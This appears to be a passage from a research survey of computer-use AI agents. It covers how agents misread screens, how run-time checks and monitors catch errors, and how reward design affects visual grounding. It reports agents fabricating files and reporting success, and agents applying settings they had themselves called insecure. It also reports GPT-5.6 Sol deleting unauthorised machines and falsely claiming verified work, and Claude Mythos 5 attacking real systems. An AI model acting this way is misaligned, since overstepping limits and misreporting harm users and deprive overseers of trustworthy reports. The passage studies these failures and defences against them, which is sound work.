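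The runs with forged messages are the clearest case of agents trusting false evidence. The website displays a message that an action worked, but the server changes nothing. The agents failed 70% of these runs. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return a purchase, received a forged confirmation and finished without checking the order's status.

Here the agent read the newest message but trusted it without checking a second source, such as the order page. In the "Save failed" case, the agent should have believed the newest message but disregarded it. Because real confirmations are nearly always true, checking a second source is most worthwhile when a mistake would be serious.

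Three agents that saw only screenshots had more basic difficulties. In 57% of their failures, they did not act effectively, such as when they clicked the same place repeatedly. They declared at most 51% of altered runs finished, but 65% to 94% of the runs they declared finished had failed.

### Going ahead despite the evidence

Some agents cause harm even though they have read the screen correctly. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, which appeared at ICLR in 2026, study computer-use agents that pursue a goal whether or not it is safe, possible or sensible. They call this *blind goal-directedness*. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 desktop tasks, with 30 for each of three patterns:

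| Pattern | Example | Agent pursued the goal blindly | Agent carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring context | Posting a file's text as a comment when the text is a threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Making assumptions | Running "a script" that tidies a folder when there are two scripts and the wrong one deletes the files | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goals | "Protecting" confidential files by giving everyone access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |

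The nine models, most of them from 2025, pursued the goal blindly in 80.8% of tasks on average:

| Model | Pursued the goal blindly | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| o4-mini | 86.6% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 73.3% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% |
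| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |

The two smallest models did the least damage, but only because they rarely completed what they started. Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably produced blind pursuit, so the rates don't estimate how often it occurs in normal use. A language model scored the runs. On 48 runs that people had also labeled, it found every case of blind pursuit they had identified, and about 9% of the cases it flagged were false alarms.

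The 80.8% also does not measure how often agents ignore the screen. DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest rate, received only the page structure and no screenshots. In many of the contradictory tasks, the problem is already visible in the user's request.

The agents often identified the problem in their reasoning but continued. GPT-4.1 quoted the threat in the file and then planned where to click to copy it. In another run, o4-mini wrote that open access to the files was insecure and recommended a safer setting, then applied the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000 GB partition would not fit on a 54 GB disk, but continued because the user had asked for it. These agents put too much weight on completing the task, and seeing the screen more accurately would not have stopped them.

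*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a similar case. When a download failed, agents invented the file's contents, saved the fake file and reported success. The agents must have registered the failure in some form, since they produced a substitute.

Similar false reports and harmful actions can therefore have different causes:

| Fault | Example | How the agent used the evidence |
|---|---|---|
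| Neglect | Declaring a robot task complete when the last frames show that it failed | It had the evidence but didn't use it |
| No check | Choosing a script by its name without opening it | It never gathered the evidence |
| Misplaced trust | Accepting a forged confirmation | It used the evidence, which was false |
| Eagerness | Applying a setting after calling it insecure | It understood the evidence and went ahead |

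To find the cause, a developer can stop the agent just before the harmful step and ask what the evidence shows. A correct answer suggests that the cause was eagerness, although the question may have prompted the agent to look again. Prompts that encourage this kind of pause helped some models. When Shayegani and colleagues told agents to reflect on the context before each step, the rate of blind pursuit fell from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4.

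### Wrong beliefs as a security weakness

In computer security, a *confused deputy* is a program that misuses its own authority because someone has misled it. Computer-use agents face this risk because they often have their user's authority to make payments, delete files and grant permissions. An agent that is wrong about what it is clicking may approve something the user never wanted.

An attacker could cause such a mistake on purpose, and the record might look like an ordinary misclick. Asking the same agent to confirm its choice offers limited protection, because it may repeat the mistake when it looks at the same screen. An independent check of the target would be more useful and would also catch accidental mistakes.

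### What laboratories have reported

Benchmark rates come from tasks that researchers designed or altered to be difficult. Laboratories' incident reports describe what happened in actual use or testing, but a few selected cases can't show how common a failure is.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes an example from the company's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had authorized the agent to delete three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find those names, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped their active processes and forcibly removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. The agent had correctly read that the names were missing, but it acted on a guess about which machines the user meant.

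In another case, the model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, despite knowing it had not. The script had inserted the expected answer. OpenAI attributes such behavior to overeagerness and to treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It found serious overreach more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, though the rate was still low. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, however, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

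OpenAI also tested the model with tools that didn't work. In some runs, the model recognized in its reasoning that the tools were unavailable, and sometimes planned to disclose this, but its final answer presented unverified work as complete. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed these cases.

eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* covers public complaints about the same model. One user acknowledged that he had let it run directly on his computer. The complaints don't establish that the model misread anything, so they are weak evidence of neglect.

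Four incidents that Anthropic investigated are a closer parallel to the experiments on perception. In each, its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation and took harmful actions there.

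Anthropic showed each tool result from that run to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly identified such evidence for only 1% of its actions. The model could recognize the evidence in isolation, but it interpreted it differently after being told that it was offline and committing to a plan.

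In July 2026, Anthropic first attributed the attacks largely to this mistaken belief. The company later wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the model said it believed. When researchers replayed one decision with stronger signs that the system was real, the share of replies acknowledging this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still took actions outside its test environment about 45% of the time, so changing its stated belief did little to change its behavior.

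Telling the model unambiguously that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The model's own recent actions seem to have weakened the reminder, much as agents' actions sustained wrong beliefs in the household experiments on belief inertia.

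Later results are better. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 takes substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and is much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test can't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one.

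## Checks added while the agent runs

Many developers build agents on models they can't retrain, but they can still change the model's inputs and control which of its actions take effect. In the Save example, the software around the model could check that the new file exists before letting the agent delete the old one.

### Instructions and extra views

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Telling GPT-5.4 to treat the screenshot as authoritative nearly closed its Perception-Fusion Gap, and Zhang and colleagues found that warning the model that the structure was stale worked about as well.

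A similar instruction barely helped four open models that had to click. In browser tasks with swapped labels, they clicked the element with the misleading text on 92% to 97% of probes with the instruction and 93% to 98% without it.

The instruction probably fails because these agents act by choosing a number from the element list. It changes which source the agent should rely on, but the agent must still act through the corrupted list. The earlier test of action formats supports this, since the same model followed the structure far less often when it answered with coordinates. However, the instruction worked on one model that answered questions but failed on other models that chose clicks, so part of the difference may come from the models.

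Instructions have also done little to improve counting; asking models to double-check added only a few points. A developer can instead make the evidence easier to see. Sun and colleagues tested this with PriVE-Tools, an extension of their benchmark that supplies boxes, outlines, crops or zoomed views of the altered part of a picture. The question stays the same, and the added views contain no text that reveals the answer.

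The table shows the better of the two views available for every subject, crops and zooms, for each model:

| Model | Better view | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in usual answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Zoom | +11.8 | −10.6 |
| GPT-5 | Crop | +4.5 | −4.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Zoom | +0.5 | −5.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Zoom | −0.7 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Zoom | −1.4 | +1.2 |
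| Qwen3-VL-32B | Crop | −2.2 | +2.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Zoom | −5.2 | +6.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | Crop | −5.7 | −2.8 |

The two closed models benefited, while most of the open ones did slightly worse. InternVL3.5-38B gave the usual answer less often, but mostly replaced it with unclear or irrelevant answers. Crops helped most with everyday objects, raising accuracy by 4.4 points on average. Neither view helped with counting, probably because a model shown a larger picture of five legs still has to count them.

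These results also come from a favorable case, because the researchers already knew which region to show. An agent that chooses its own crops may enlarge the wrong part of the screen.

### Comparing the screen before and after

Estimate-Verify-Update has the agent compare each result with what it expected. Other systems use a separate model call for this. In *Coati* (2026), a system for phone agents, a small model receives the screens from before and after an action along with the expected outcome, and its verdict is added to the agent's history. A faster check counts consecutive failed attempts at the same action without an extra model call, which could stop an agent from endlessly clicking a button that doesn't respond.

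In *EchoPath* (2026), the verifier is prompted to count a step as successful only if the new screenshot shows the expected outcome or other evidence proves it. It must not infer success from an app's icon or from where it assumes keyboard input is going. For edits, it must also check for signs of unsaved changes.

Such a verifier would probably catch a "Save failed" message, but it could accept a forged confirmation because the screen would show the expected outcome. It also runs after the action, so it can't stop the agent from deleting a file.

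### Checking the target before a click

Zhang and colleagues tested two checks that run before a click. The first, a *certificate check*, crops the screenshot at the proposed element's position and tests whether the pixels show the target. If they don't, it blocks the click. The second, a *consistency gate*, starts with the same test, but if the test fails, it searches the other elements on the screen for one whose pixels match.

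The researchers compared both with the prompt and with no defense, using the same browser probes and four open models:

| Defense | Followed the misleading text | Refused to click | Clicked correctly | Extra queries per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98% | 0% | 0–4% | 0 |
| Prompt | 92–97% | 0% | 0–5% | 0 |
| Certificate check | 22–38% | 59–77% | 0–4% | 1 |
| Consistency gate | 28–43% | 0% | 25–44% | 1.8–2.0 |

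The consistency gate cut the error rate by 24 to 44 percentage points and was the only defense that completed many more of the clicks. But it never refused, and roughly 30% of its clicks went wrong in ways other than following the misleading text, bringing its total failure rate to between 56% and 75%. The certificate check completed almost nothing, but it let through wrong clicks on only about 23% to 40% of the probes, so it is the safer choice when a wrong click would do lasting damage.

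The gate was weaker on crowded phone screens, where it needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra queries per action and errors fell by only 3 to 28 points. Both checks also depend on the positions in the element list. If a position is wrong, the software crops the wrong part of the screen, and even a perfect reading of that crop can't verify the click.

A model trained to check clicks can do so in more detail. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts a red X on the screenshot where the agent plans to click. The trained critic identifies what is under the X, predicts what the click will do, and either approves the click or explains the problem so that the agent can revise its action. A second part of the system keeps a summary of what the agent has achieved.

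On a set of web tasks, the success rate rose from 13.0% to 25.3% for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 30.5% to 45.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Much of the gain came from the summary. In a separate comparison, the summary alone raised Gemini's success rate by 13 points, compared with 5 points for the click check alone.

The critic can pick up a false expectation from the agent's words. An agent might write "click the Save button" while its coordinates point to empty space, and a critic that relies on the description would approve the click. Lee and colleagues therefore hid the agent's description in 30% of the training examples. Success on a set of phone tasks was 51.5% with this step and 47.1% without it. A different critic, which the researchers describe as relying too heavily on the agent's stated intent, lowered Gemini's success on the web tasks from 30.5% to 22.1%.

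### Requiring evidence before a tool runs

*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) extends this idea from clicks to other actions. Its *evidence-carrying agents* can propose any action, but software runs it only after separate programs have confirmed the facts that make it safe, without counting the agent's own statements as evidence.

Each type of action has a list of required claims. Before an agent sends an email, for example, the system must establish that the recipient is trusted, that the user intended the message and that the attachment is allowed. Programs read the page code, the accessibility tree and the text in the screenshot, then produce a certificate for each claim they can support. Each certificate has fixed fields, including the type of claim, the value, its location, its source and a confidence score.

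A fixed rule then allows the action only if an acceptable certificate supports every required claim. The system can ask the user when evidence is incomplete and the action is reversible, and it blocks actions that the evidence contradicts. A similar rule for the Save example could require a file listing that shows the new report before the agent may delete the old one.

The researchers bound the chance that an unsupported claim leads the system to allow an action it should have stopped:

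P(wrongly allowed) ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + ∑ₚ εₚ

Here δ_schema is the chance that the list omits a necessary claim, δ_impl is the chance that a software flaw lets the action bypass the rule, and εₚ is the chance that the system wrongly certifies the unsupported claim *p*. Suppose an action depends on two unsupported claims, each with a 1% chance of false certification, and that δ_schema is 2% and δ_impl is 0.5%. The total is at most 4.5%.

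In 200 constructed tasks, the system blocked all 140 unsafe actions and completed all 60 legitimate tasks. Blocking 140 out of 140 is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2.7%. In a smaller browser test, the system blocked all 85 unsafe actions but completed only about 86% of the legitimate tasks.

Language models did much worse as judges of the same kind of action. GPT-5.4 approved 99% of the unsafe actions in one test. Deliberating over several turns lowered this to 79%, but the judge then also rejected 29% of the legitimate tasks. When the planning model could issue its own certificates, every unsafe action in a larger replay passed the check. This design therefore has to keep certifying an action separate from proposing it.

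The weak points are the verifiers and the list of claims. When the system consulted only one source, 40% of the attacks based on false beliefs succeeded. In a stress test where attackers could remove or rename the fields that a parser reads, 428 of 600 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.4 identified only 46% of the claims that experts considered necessary for 12 new tools, although repairs and expert review raised this to 100%.

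Information from a trustworthy source can still be out of date. A rule that checks only where a price came from would accept an old price in the page's code, because it comes from the genuine website.

### Watching for changes while the agent reasons

Even after a check confirms the right button, the click can go wrong if the screen changes first. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) proposes taking a new screenshot immediately before each click and cancelling the click if the screen has changed suspiciously. Comparing the whole screen raises false alarms over small animations, but comparing only the area around the target can miss a dialog that opens elsewhere.

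Su and colleagues replace the single comparison with NightWatch, a small model of 0.8 billion parameters that monitors the screen at ten frames per second. It answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the target is still there, and software acts on the probabilities in three ways:

- **Interrupt.** If a new dialog, error or page appears while the agent is reasoning, the software cancels the reasoning and restarts it with a new screenshot.
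- **Void.** If the target has probably gone or changed, the software discards the pending click.
- **Wake.** After an action, the software takes the next screenshot once the screen has settled, instead of after a fixed delay.

In the color-matching game, the model gave a probability of 0.97 that the cyan swatch was no longer in place. This exceeded the 0.8 threshold, so the software discarded the click. The agent then chose correctly from the new screen.

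On 49 web tasks with changing content, NightWatch raised the larger agent's success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%, or 7 more successes in 147 runs. That difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and the smaller agent's success rate didn't change. Checking pixels before each click lowered the larger agent's success rate to 33.3%, mostly because the check flagged harmless updates as problems.

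The evidence on timing is stronger. On ordinary desktop tasks, NightWatch cut the time spent outside the agent's reasoning by 33% and the total time by 8%, while success stayed about the same. On the web tasks, the rule that voids clicks reduced clicks on changed targets from 15.9% to 3.6% of all clicks.

NightWatch can fail by missing a relevant change or by interrupting over an irrelevant one. It also can't help if the agent ignores the current screenshot, or if the screen changes faster than the agent can reason, because then every new screenshot is out of date before the agent acts.

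### Reading the program's state directly

The most extensive change is to stop using the screen as the main source of information. In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) built an agent that works mostly through code, reading and editing the files and databases behind each application. A spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 might contain either a typed number or a formula, and the agent can use code to check which. For steps that need the screen, such as dragging an object, the main agent calls a second agent that uses screenshots and clicks.

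With Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long desktop tasks, full success rose from 20.6% for an agent that used screenshots to 26.9%, or about seven more tasks. The average cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80.

The design also changes how the agent divides its work, so reading files doesn't explain all of the gain. When the researchers gave the main agent control of the screen again, success fell to 18.5%, which suggests the source of information matters. But a simple version with only a command line reached 15.7%, so code alone wasn't enough. On a benchmark of shorter tasks, StateAct scored 78.4%, almost the same as the screenshot agent's 77.3%.

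This approach is consistent with the finding that agents trust page code too much. A saved file is often the result the user wants, and a command can inspect its current contents, while a page's code may be an outdated description of what the user sees. StateAct's browser component also relies on page code, so it could still trust that code too much. Files offer little help when the task is to judge how a chart looks.

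When the agent finishes, a separate *finish gate* inspects the saved result. It receives the user's instruction and access to the computer, but not the agent's account of its work, so a confident report can't affect the check. In one case, a calendar file in the Downloads folder contained all 14 events, but the gate found only 8 saved in the calendar itself.

The gate was much worse at catching wrong values. It passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, including 14 with problems that a check of the file's structure could have caught. Most of the others contained errors in values or reasoning. If the agent misunderstands which sales to add up, a checker that interprets the instruction the same way will get the same wrong total, even if it never sees the agent's account.

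### Cost, refusals and completed tasks

Four of these systems have results for whole tasks. The researchers used different models and tasks, so the rows are not a ranking of the systems.

| System | Cost | Refusals or cancellations | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click critic with history summary | 17.4 seconds per step, up from 8.2 | Returns flawed actions for revision | 13.0% to 25.3% with Qwen3-VL-32B |
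| Evidence-carrying agents | Under 0.2 seconds per task to gather evidence | Blocked every unsafe action in two tests | 100% and 86% of legitimate tasks |
| NightWatch | One extra GPU, but 8% less total time on desktop tasks | Voided clicks on 6% of steps on changing pages | 39.5% to 44.2% with the larger agent |
| StateAct | $7.80 per task, down from about $72 | Finish gate wrongly rejected 1 of 29 successes | 20.6% to 26.9% |

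A check can refuse more correct actions than wrong ones, because most actions are correct. In the browser tests, the certificate check raised the error rate on clicks with no conflict to between 6% and 10%. These figures suggest that if 10 clicks in 1,000 involved a conflict, the check would prevent about 6 to 8 wrong clicks and refuse roughly 50 to 100 good ones. On phone screens, it could refuse more than 400 good ones.

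That would be intolerable for every click on a website, but reasonable before an agent deletes a file or sends money. A developer can also choose a check with fewer false alarms for these actions. For example, listing the folder takes one command and would reveal a missing report before the agent deletes the old version.

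## Why rewarding correct answers does not teach a model to look

A run-time check can stop an agent from acting on a wrong belief, but it doesn't make the model less likely to form one. Training might, and a common method is to reward the model for correct answers. This assumes that the model must look at an image to answer questions about it. Blind runs show that models can answer many of these questions without the image, so the reward may teach something other than looking.

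### The same reward for reading and guessing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses questions whose answers software can check, such as the size of an angle. GRPO, the RLVR algorithm that also trained some of the household agents, compares the rewards of several answers to the same question:

*Aᵢ* = ( *rᵢ* − mean(*r*) ) / std(*r*)

Here *rᵢ* is the reward for answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes every token of an answer, including the reasoning that led to it, more likely if the advantage *Aᵢ* is positive and less likely if it is negative.

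Suppose a model writes five answers to a question about a diagram, and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.2, and each wrong one about −0.8. The two correct answers get the same advantage even if one came from reading the diagram and the other from guessing 60 degrees because textbook problems often use that angle.

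Over many questions, a model gets more reward from reading the image than from guessing if reading leads to correct answers more often. How strongly training encourages the model to look therefore depends on how much the image improves its chance of answering correctly.

### Learning geometry from gray canvases

Ye and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of training comes from the images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and varied what accompanied each question. They tested every version on new problems with real diagrams. The untrained model answered 17.5% of these problems correctly.

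| Shown during training | Gain with real test images (points) | Share of the real-image gain |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 23.8 | 100% |
| Written caption | 17.1 | 72% |
| No image | 13.7 | 57% |
| Gray canvas | 12.5 | 52% |

Training with a gray canvas, which contains no information about the problem, produced about half the gain of training with real diagrams. The researchers call these improvements *blind gains*. In the 7-billion-parameter model, real diagrams raised accuracy from 23.5% to 48.3%, and gray canvases raised it to 42.8%, or 78% of the gain. The 78% figure comes from one training run with each kind of image and has a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 92%.

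The 3-billion-parameter models still used images during the test. When tested without images, no version gained more than 5 points. The blind-trained models had become better at answering questions about diagrams without seeing any during training. Most likely, they could already read much of what the diagrams showed, and training improved the later steps, such as the algebra.

Gray canvases still produced 51% of the gain on questions where the untrained model already gave an answer that software could extract, so tidier formatting doesn't explain the result. The choice of model may matter more, since earlier research found that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random.

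### Better scores with worse grounding

To find out which visual skills had changed, Ye and colleagues used synthetic pictures and three kinds of question:

- **Cued readout.** A mark shows which point to read, and the model gives its coordinate.
- **Find-and-bind.** The question names a point, and the model has to find it and read its coordinate.
- **Discovery.** The question gives only a relation, such as "the point with the smallest y-coordinate", so the model must also work out which point it is.

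Geometry training raised cued readout by 14.3 points with real diagrams and 13.8 with gray canvases. Find-and-bind, the researchers' test of grounding, hardly changed with real diagrams (+1.8) and fell slightly with gray canvases (−2.8).

Longer training made grounding worse. The researchers trained the smaller model for 400 steps with real diagrams, in two separate runs:

| Training step | Geometry score, two runs | Grounding score, two runs |
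|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% and 42.8% | 47.7% and 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% and 49.6% | 45.0% and 44.7% |
| 400 | 43.6% and 45.3% | 40.7% and 41.3% |

A developer who watched only the geometry score would see a large improvement and miss the lost skill. The text agent that Engländer and colleagues trained narrowly on AppWorld showed a similar trade-off. It succeeded more often but made less use of the solutions it saw.

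The cause of the grounding loss is uncertain. These runs were longer than the earlier ones, but they also trained the vision encoder and used unfiltered problems and a different reward. The loss isn't inevitable, since 100 steps with real diagrams raised the larger model's grounding score by 3.5 points.

The damage may not come from training on real images. Three models trained with gray canvases each failed 45 to 51 grounding pairs that the untrained model had solved. All three failed the same 39 of these pairs, nearly always with the same wrong answers. Models trained on real diagrams often made these errors too.

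### Making the image necessary

Ye and colleagues propose a design rule for training tasks, which they call *visual resolvability*. A correct answer must require the image, and the task must still be learnable. The second condition matters because GRPO learns from differences within a group. If all five answers are right or all five are wrong, correctness gives it nothing to compare. When each answer has probability *p* of being correct, the chance that a group of five contains both kinds is:

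P(mixed) = 1 − *p*⁵ − (1 − *p*)⁵

This is 94% when *p* is 0.5 but only 5% when *p* is 0.01, so a model learns very slowly from questions it almost never gets right.

The researchers applied the rule to pictures of labeled points on a coordinate grid. In one picture, the lowest point is K8, at (−1, −1). The question is, "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The correct answer is −1. A second picture is the same except that K8 is at (6, −1). K8 is still the lowest point, but the correct answer is 6.

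A pair's score is the product of the scores on its two pictures, each 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both. The correct answers are −1 for the first picture and 6 for the second, so any single answer is wrong for at least one of them and the pair scores 0. This proof assumes the model always gives its most likely answer, because a model that picks answers at random could occasionally get both right.

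The training reward, however, scores each picture separately, so a model that always answers −1 would earn a reward for the first picture. Guessing still rarely earns a reward because the coordinates have 14 possible values. When given the training questions without images, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model got only 133 of its 46,080 answers right.

The training set has 2,880 prompts, made from 720 scene designs with 8 or 12 points. Half ask for a coordinate and half ask which point fits the relation. In some pairs, the lowest point changes. In others, the picture changes but the answer stays the same, so a model can't succeed just by answering differently whenever the picture changes.

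### What the model learned from the new task

The researchers used standard GRPO, with half the reward for a correct answer and half for the required format, whereas methods such as PAPO change the training objective. The test used new scenes with 20 points, more than any scene in training. Discovery accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. When gray canvases replaced the test images, accuracy fell to zero.

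Two comparisons help show where the gain came from. One replaced every training image with a gray canvas. The other kept the real images but added a caption that often contained enough information to answer the question. The table averages three runs of each kind after 30 steps:

| Training input | Correct answers in training at step 30 | Change in discovery accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | 97% to 99% | +32.3 |
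| Real image and caption | 97% to 99% | +12.0 |
| Gray canvas | 2% to 5% | −3.0 |

The gray-canvas runs show that the model needed real images to learn the skill. But the model earned almost no reward for correctness in those runs, so it had little to learn from in any case.

The caption runs are more revealing because they had the same images and ended with nearly the same reward, yet their gain was nearly two thirds smaller. From the captions alone, the untrained model could answer 58% of the discovery questions about 8-point scenes and 44.5% of those about 12-point scenes. The questions it couldn't answer this way may explain why these runs still gained something. With captions in the test too, these models reached at most 65.5%, so the lack of captions in the original test doesn't explain the gap.

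The training reward was also a poor guide to when learning had finished. It passed 97% by step 13, but discovery accuracy on crowded scenes kept rising until step 75.

The vision encoder stayed fixed during training, so the language model received the same visual tokens for a picture before and after. The encoder's output must therefore already have contained the information needed for the higher score. The untrained model's errors were perception failures, since nothing conflicted with the picture, but correcting them didn't require a better encoder.

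The skill carried over to a separate find-and-bind test, where accuracy on pairs rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. But after 30 steps of training on coordinate scenes alone, accuracy on ordinary visual questions fell from 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on one third coordinate scenes and two thirds ordinary questions gave 51.9% and kept more than 80% of the discovery gain. Training only on ordinary questions gave 54.8% but no discovery gain. Each mixture had a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

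### Why reasoning improves faster than perception

Training on tasks that require the image doesn't always teach a model to look. In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied two tasks that a model can't solve reliably without seeing the picture: Sudoku and graph coloring, in which connected points must have different colors. Two models with about 2 billion parameters first wrote down what the picture showed, then solved the puzzle.

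This format let the researchers score perception and reasoning separately. They counted perception as correct if the written version matched the picture exactly. To measure reasoning, they gave the model a correct written version and checked its solution. Reinforcement learning improved reasoning more than perception in all four combinations of model and task.

The favored explanation is that the reward for a correct solution reflects reasoning more than perception. A model that transcribes the puzzle perfectly gets no reward if it then makes a mistake solving it. Across sampled answers, the reward's correlation was 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning and 0.34 to 0.43 with correct perception.

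They also tested a simpler explanation, which is that the transcription is short and so has little influence on training. This held for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate written solutions. The transcription made up about 2% of the text, and giving it more weight raised the share of puzzles solved by 10.0 to 13.8 points. In reinforcement learning, the same change made results worse. What usually helped was a separate reward for perception:

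*R* = α *a*ₚ + (1 − α) *a*

Here *a*ₚ is 1 if the transcription is correct, *a* is 1 if the solution is correct, and α sets the balance between them.

| Task and model | Solved with the ordinary reward | Solved with the perception reward |
|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring, Qwen3-VL-2B | 18.8% | 22.4% |
| Graph coloring, InternVL3.5-2B | 20.6% | 22.6% |
| Sudoku, Qwen3-VL-2B | 50.6% | 56.6% |
| Sudoku, InternVL3.5-2B | 40.2% | 38.6% |

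These figures use the best α for each row, which probably overstates the method's benefit. The two smallest differences amount to 8 and 10 of the 500 test puzzles. A larger α also tended to improve perception but worsen reasoning.

The results are consistent with those of Ye and colleagues if the effect of rewarding answers depends on how much reasoning follows perception. In the K8 question, a model that finds the lowest point and reads its position has almost finished, so rewarding the answer is nearly the same as rewarding perception. In Sudoku, the model still has to make dozens of deductions after it reads the grid.

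### Whether answer-only rewards produce empty tool calls

In their audit of cropping, Wang and colleagues suggested that rewarding only the final answer causes models to request crops they don't use. A run that relies on its crop and a run that ignores it receive the same reward if both answer correctly. In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument and add that such a reward also can't identify a crop that turned a right answer into a wrong one.

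Wang and colleagues noted that testing the idea would require training runs that differ only in their reward. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) carried out such runs in *When Should a VLM Look?*. They call a crop *spurious* unless it raises the probability of the correct answer by more than a small margin over both answering immediately and seeing random patches from the same image. One of their rewards gives a bonus for non-spurious crops and a small penalty for spurious ones.

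All the runs started from a model that had learned to crop by imitating recorded examples. These are the results on V\*, the benchmark of small objects in large photographs:

| Training | Accuracy | Crops per question | Spurious crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 71.7% | 2.68 | 88.2% |
| Imitation, then answer-only reward | 80.1% | 1.84 | 82.1% |
| Imitation, then reward for useful crops | 89.5% | 1.78 | 31.4% |

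The model was already making spurious crops before reinforcement learning began, so the answer-only reward didn't create them. That reward lowered spurious crops from about 2.4 to 1.5 per question, while useful crops stayed at about 0.3. Rewarding useful crops raised their number to 1.2. This experiment contradicts the hypothesis about where spurious crops come from, but supports its claim that an answer-only reward does little to replace them with useful ones.

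The spurious rate gives the third model an advantage, because that model's training rewarded the same two comparisons the rate uses. But the third model also did better on a separate check. When the researchers stopped each run after its first crop, accuracy was 11.0 points higher with the real crop than with a random patch for the third model, and 1.7 points higher for the second.

Other answer-only training has had different results. Mini-o3, which was also rewarded only for its answers, made spurious crops only 40.7% of the time in the same evaluation. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model that received its crops and another that received only a note that the image had been skipped. With the same reinforcement learning settings, the first stopped using tools by step 300, while the second settled at a tool-call rate of 75%.

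The second model's calls could not supply any visual evidence, yet the reward did not eliminate them. Shao and colleagues argue that writing down where to look and what to find helps by itself. An answer-only reward can therefore lead to useful calls, empty calls or no calls, depending on the starting model and the task.

### From coordinate scenes to screens

Ye and colleagues suggest that tool-use tasks could also be designed so that the returned result determines the answer, but they haven't tested this. Their scenes are plain diagrams, and they trained only two models from one family. Even between diagrams, the skill transferred unevenly. The run that gained 18 points on find-and-bind gained only about 3 on reading marked values in a different format.

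Ordinary software tasks break the design rule in a way that coordinate scenes don't. Suppose one save in a hundred fails, and an agent always reports success after a successful save but reports failure after only 1% of failed ones. After a successful save, all five reports in a GRPO group are correct, so GRPO has nothing to compare. After a failed save, the group contains at least one correct report about 5% of the time, so only about one task in 2,000 provides a useful comparison.

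If developers made half the training saves fail and changed only the notice on the screen, this figure would rise to about one task in 40. The agent might also learn to expect failures that are rare in normal use. Mixing in ordinary tasks could limit this problem, as it limited the loss of accuracy on ordinary questions, but nobody has shown that it would work for screens.

Page structure usually agrees with the screen, so during training an agent could earn the reward from that text, just as a model could from the captions. The caption experiment suggests that such an agent would learn less about reading the screen, but the experiment used static diagrams and did not involve choosing actions.

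Long tasks also weaken the link between perception and reward. If an agent reads a notice correctly and then needs 20 more steps, each with a 95% chance of success, it completes the task only 36% of the time. The correct reading would often go unrewarded, as a correct transcription does in Sudoku. The coordinate questions have no earlier actions that could create a false expectation, so they can't show whether this training would reduce belief inertia.

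## Training objectives that tie outputs to the image

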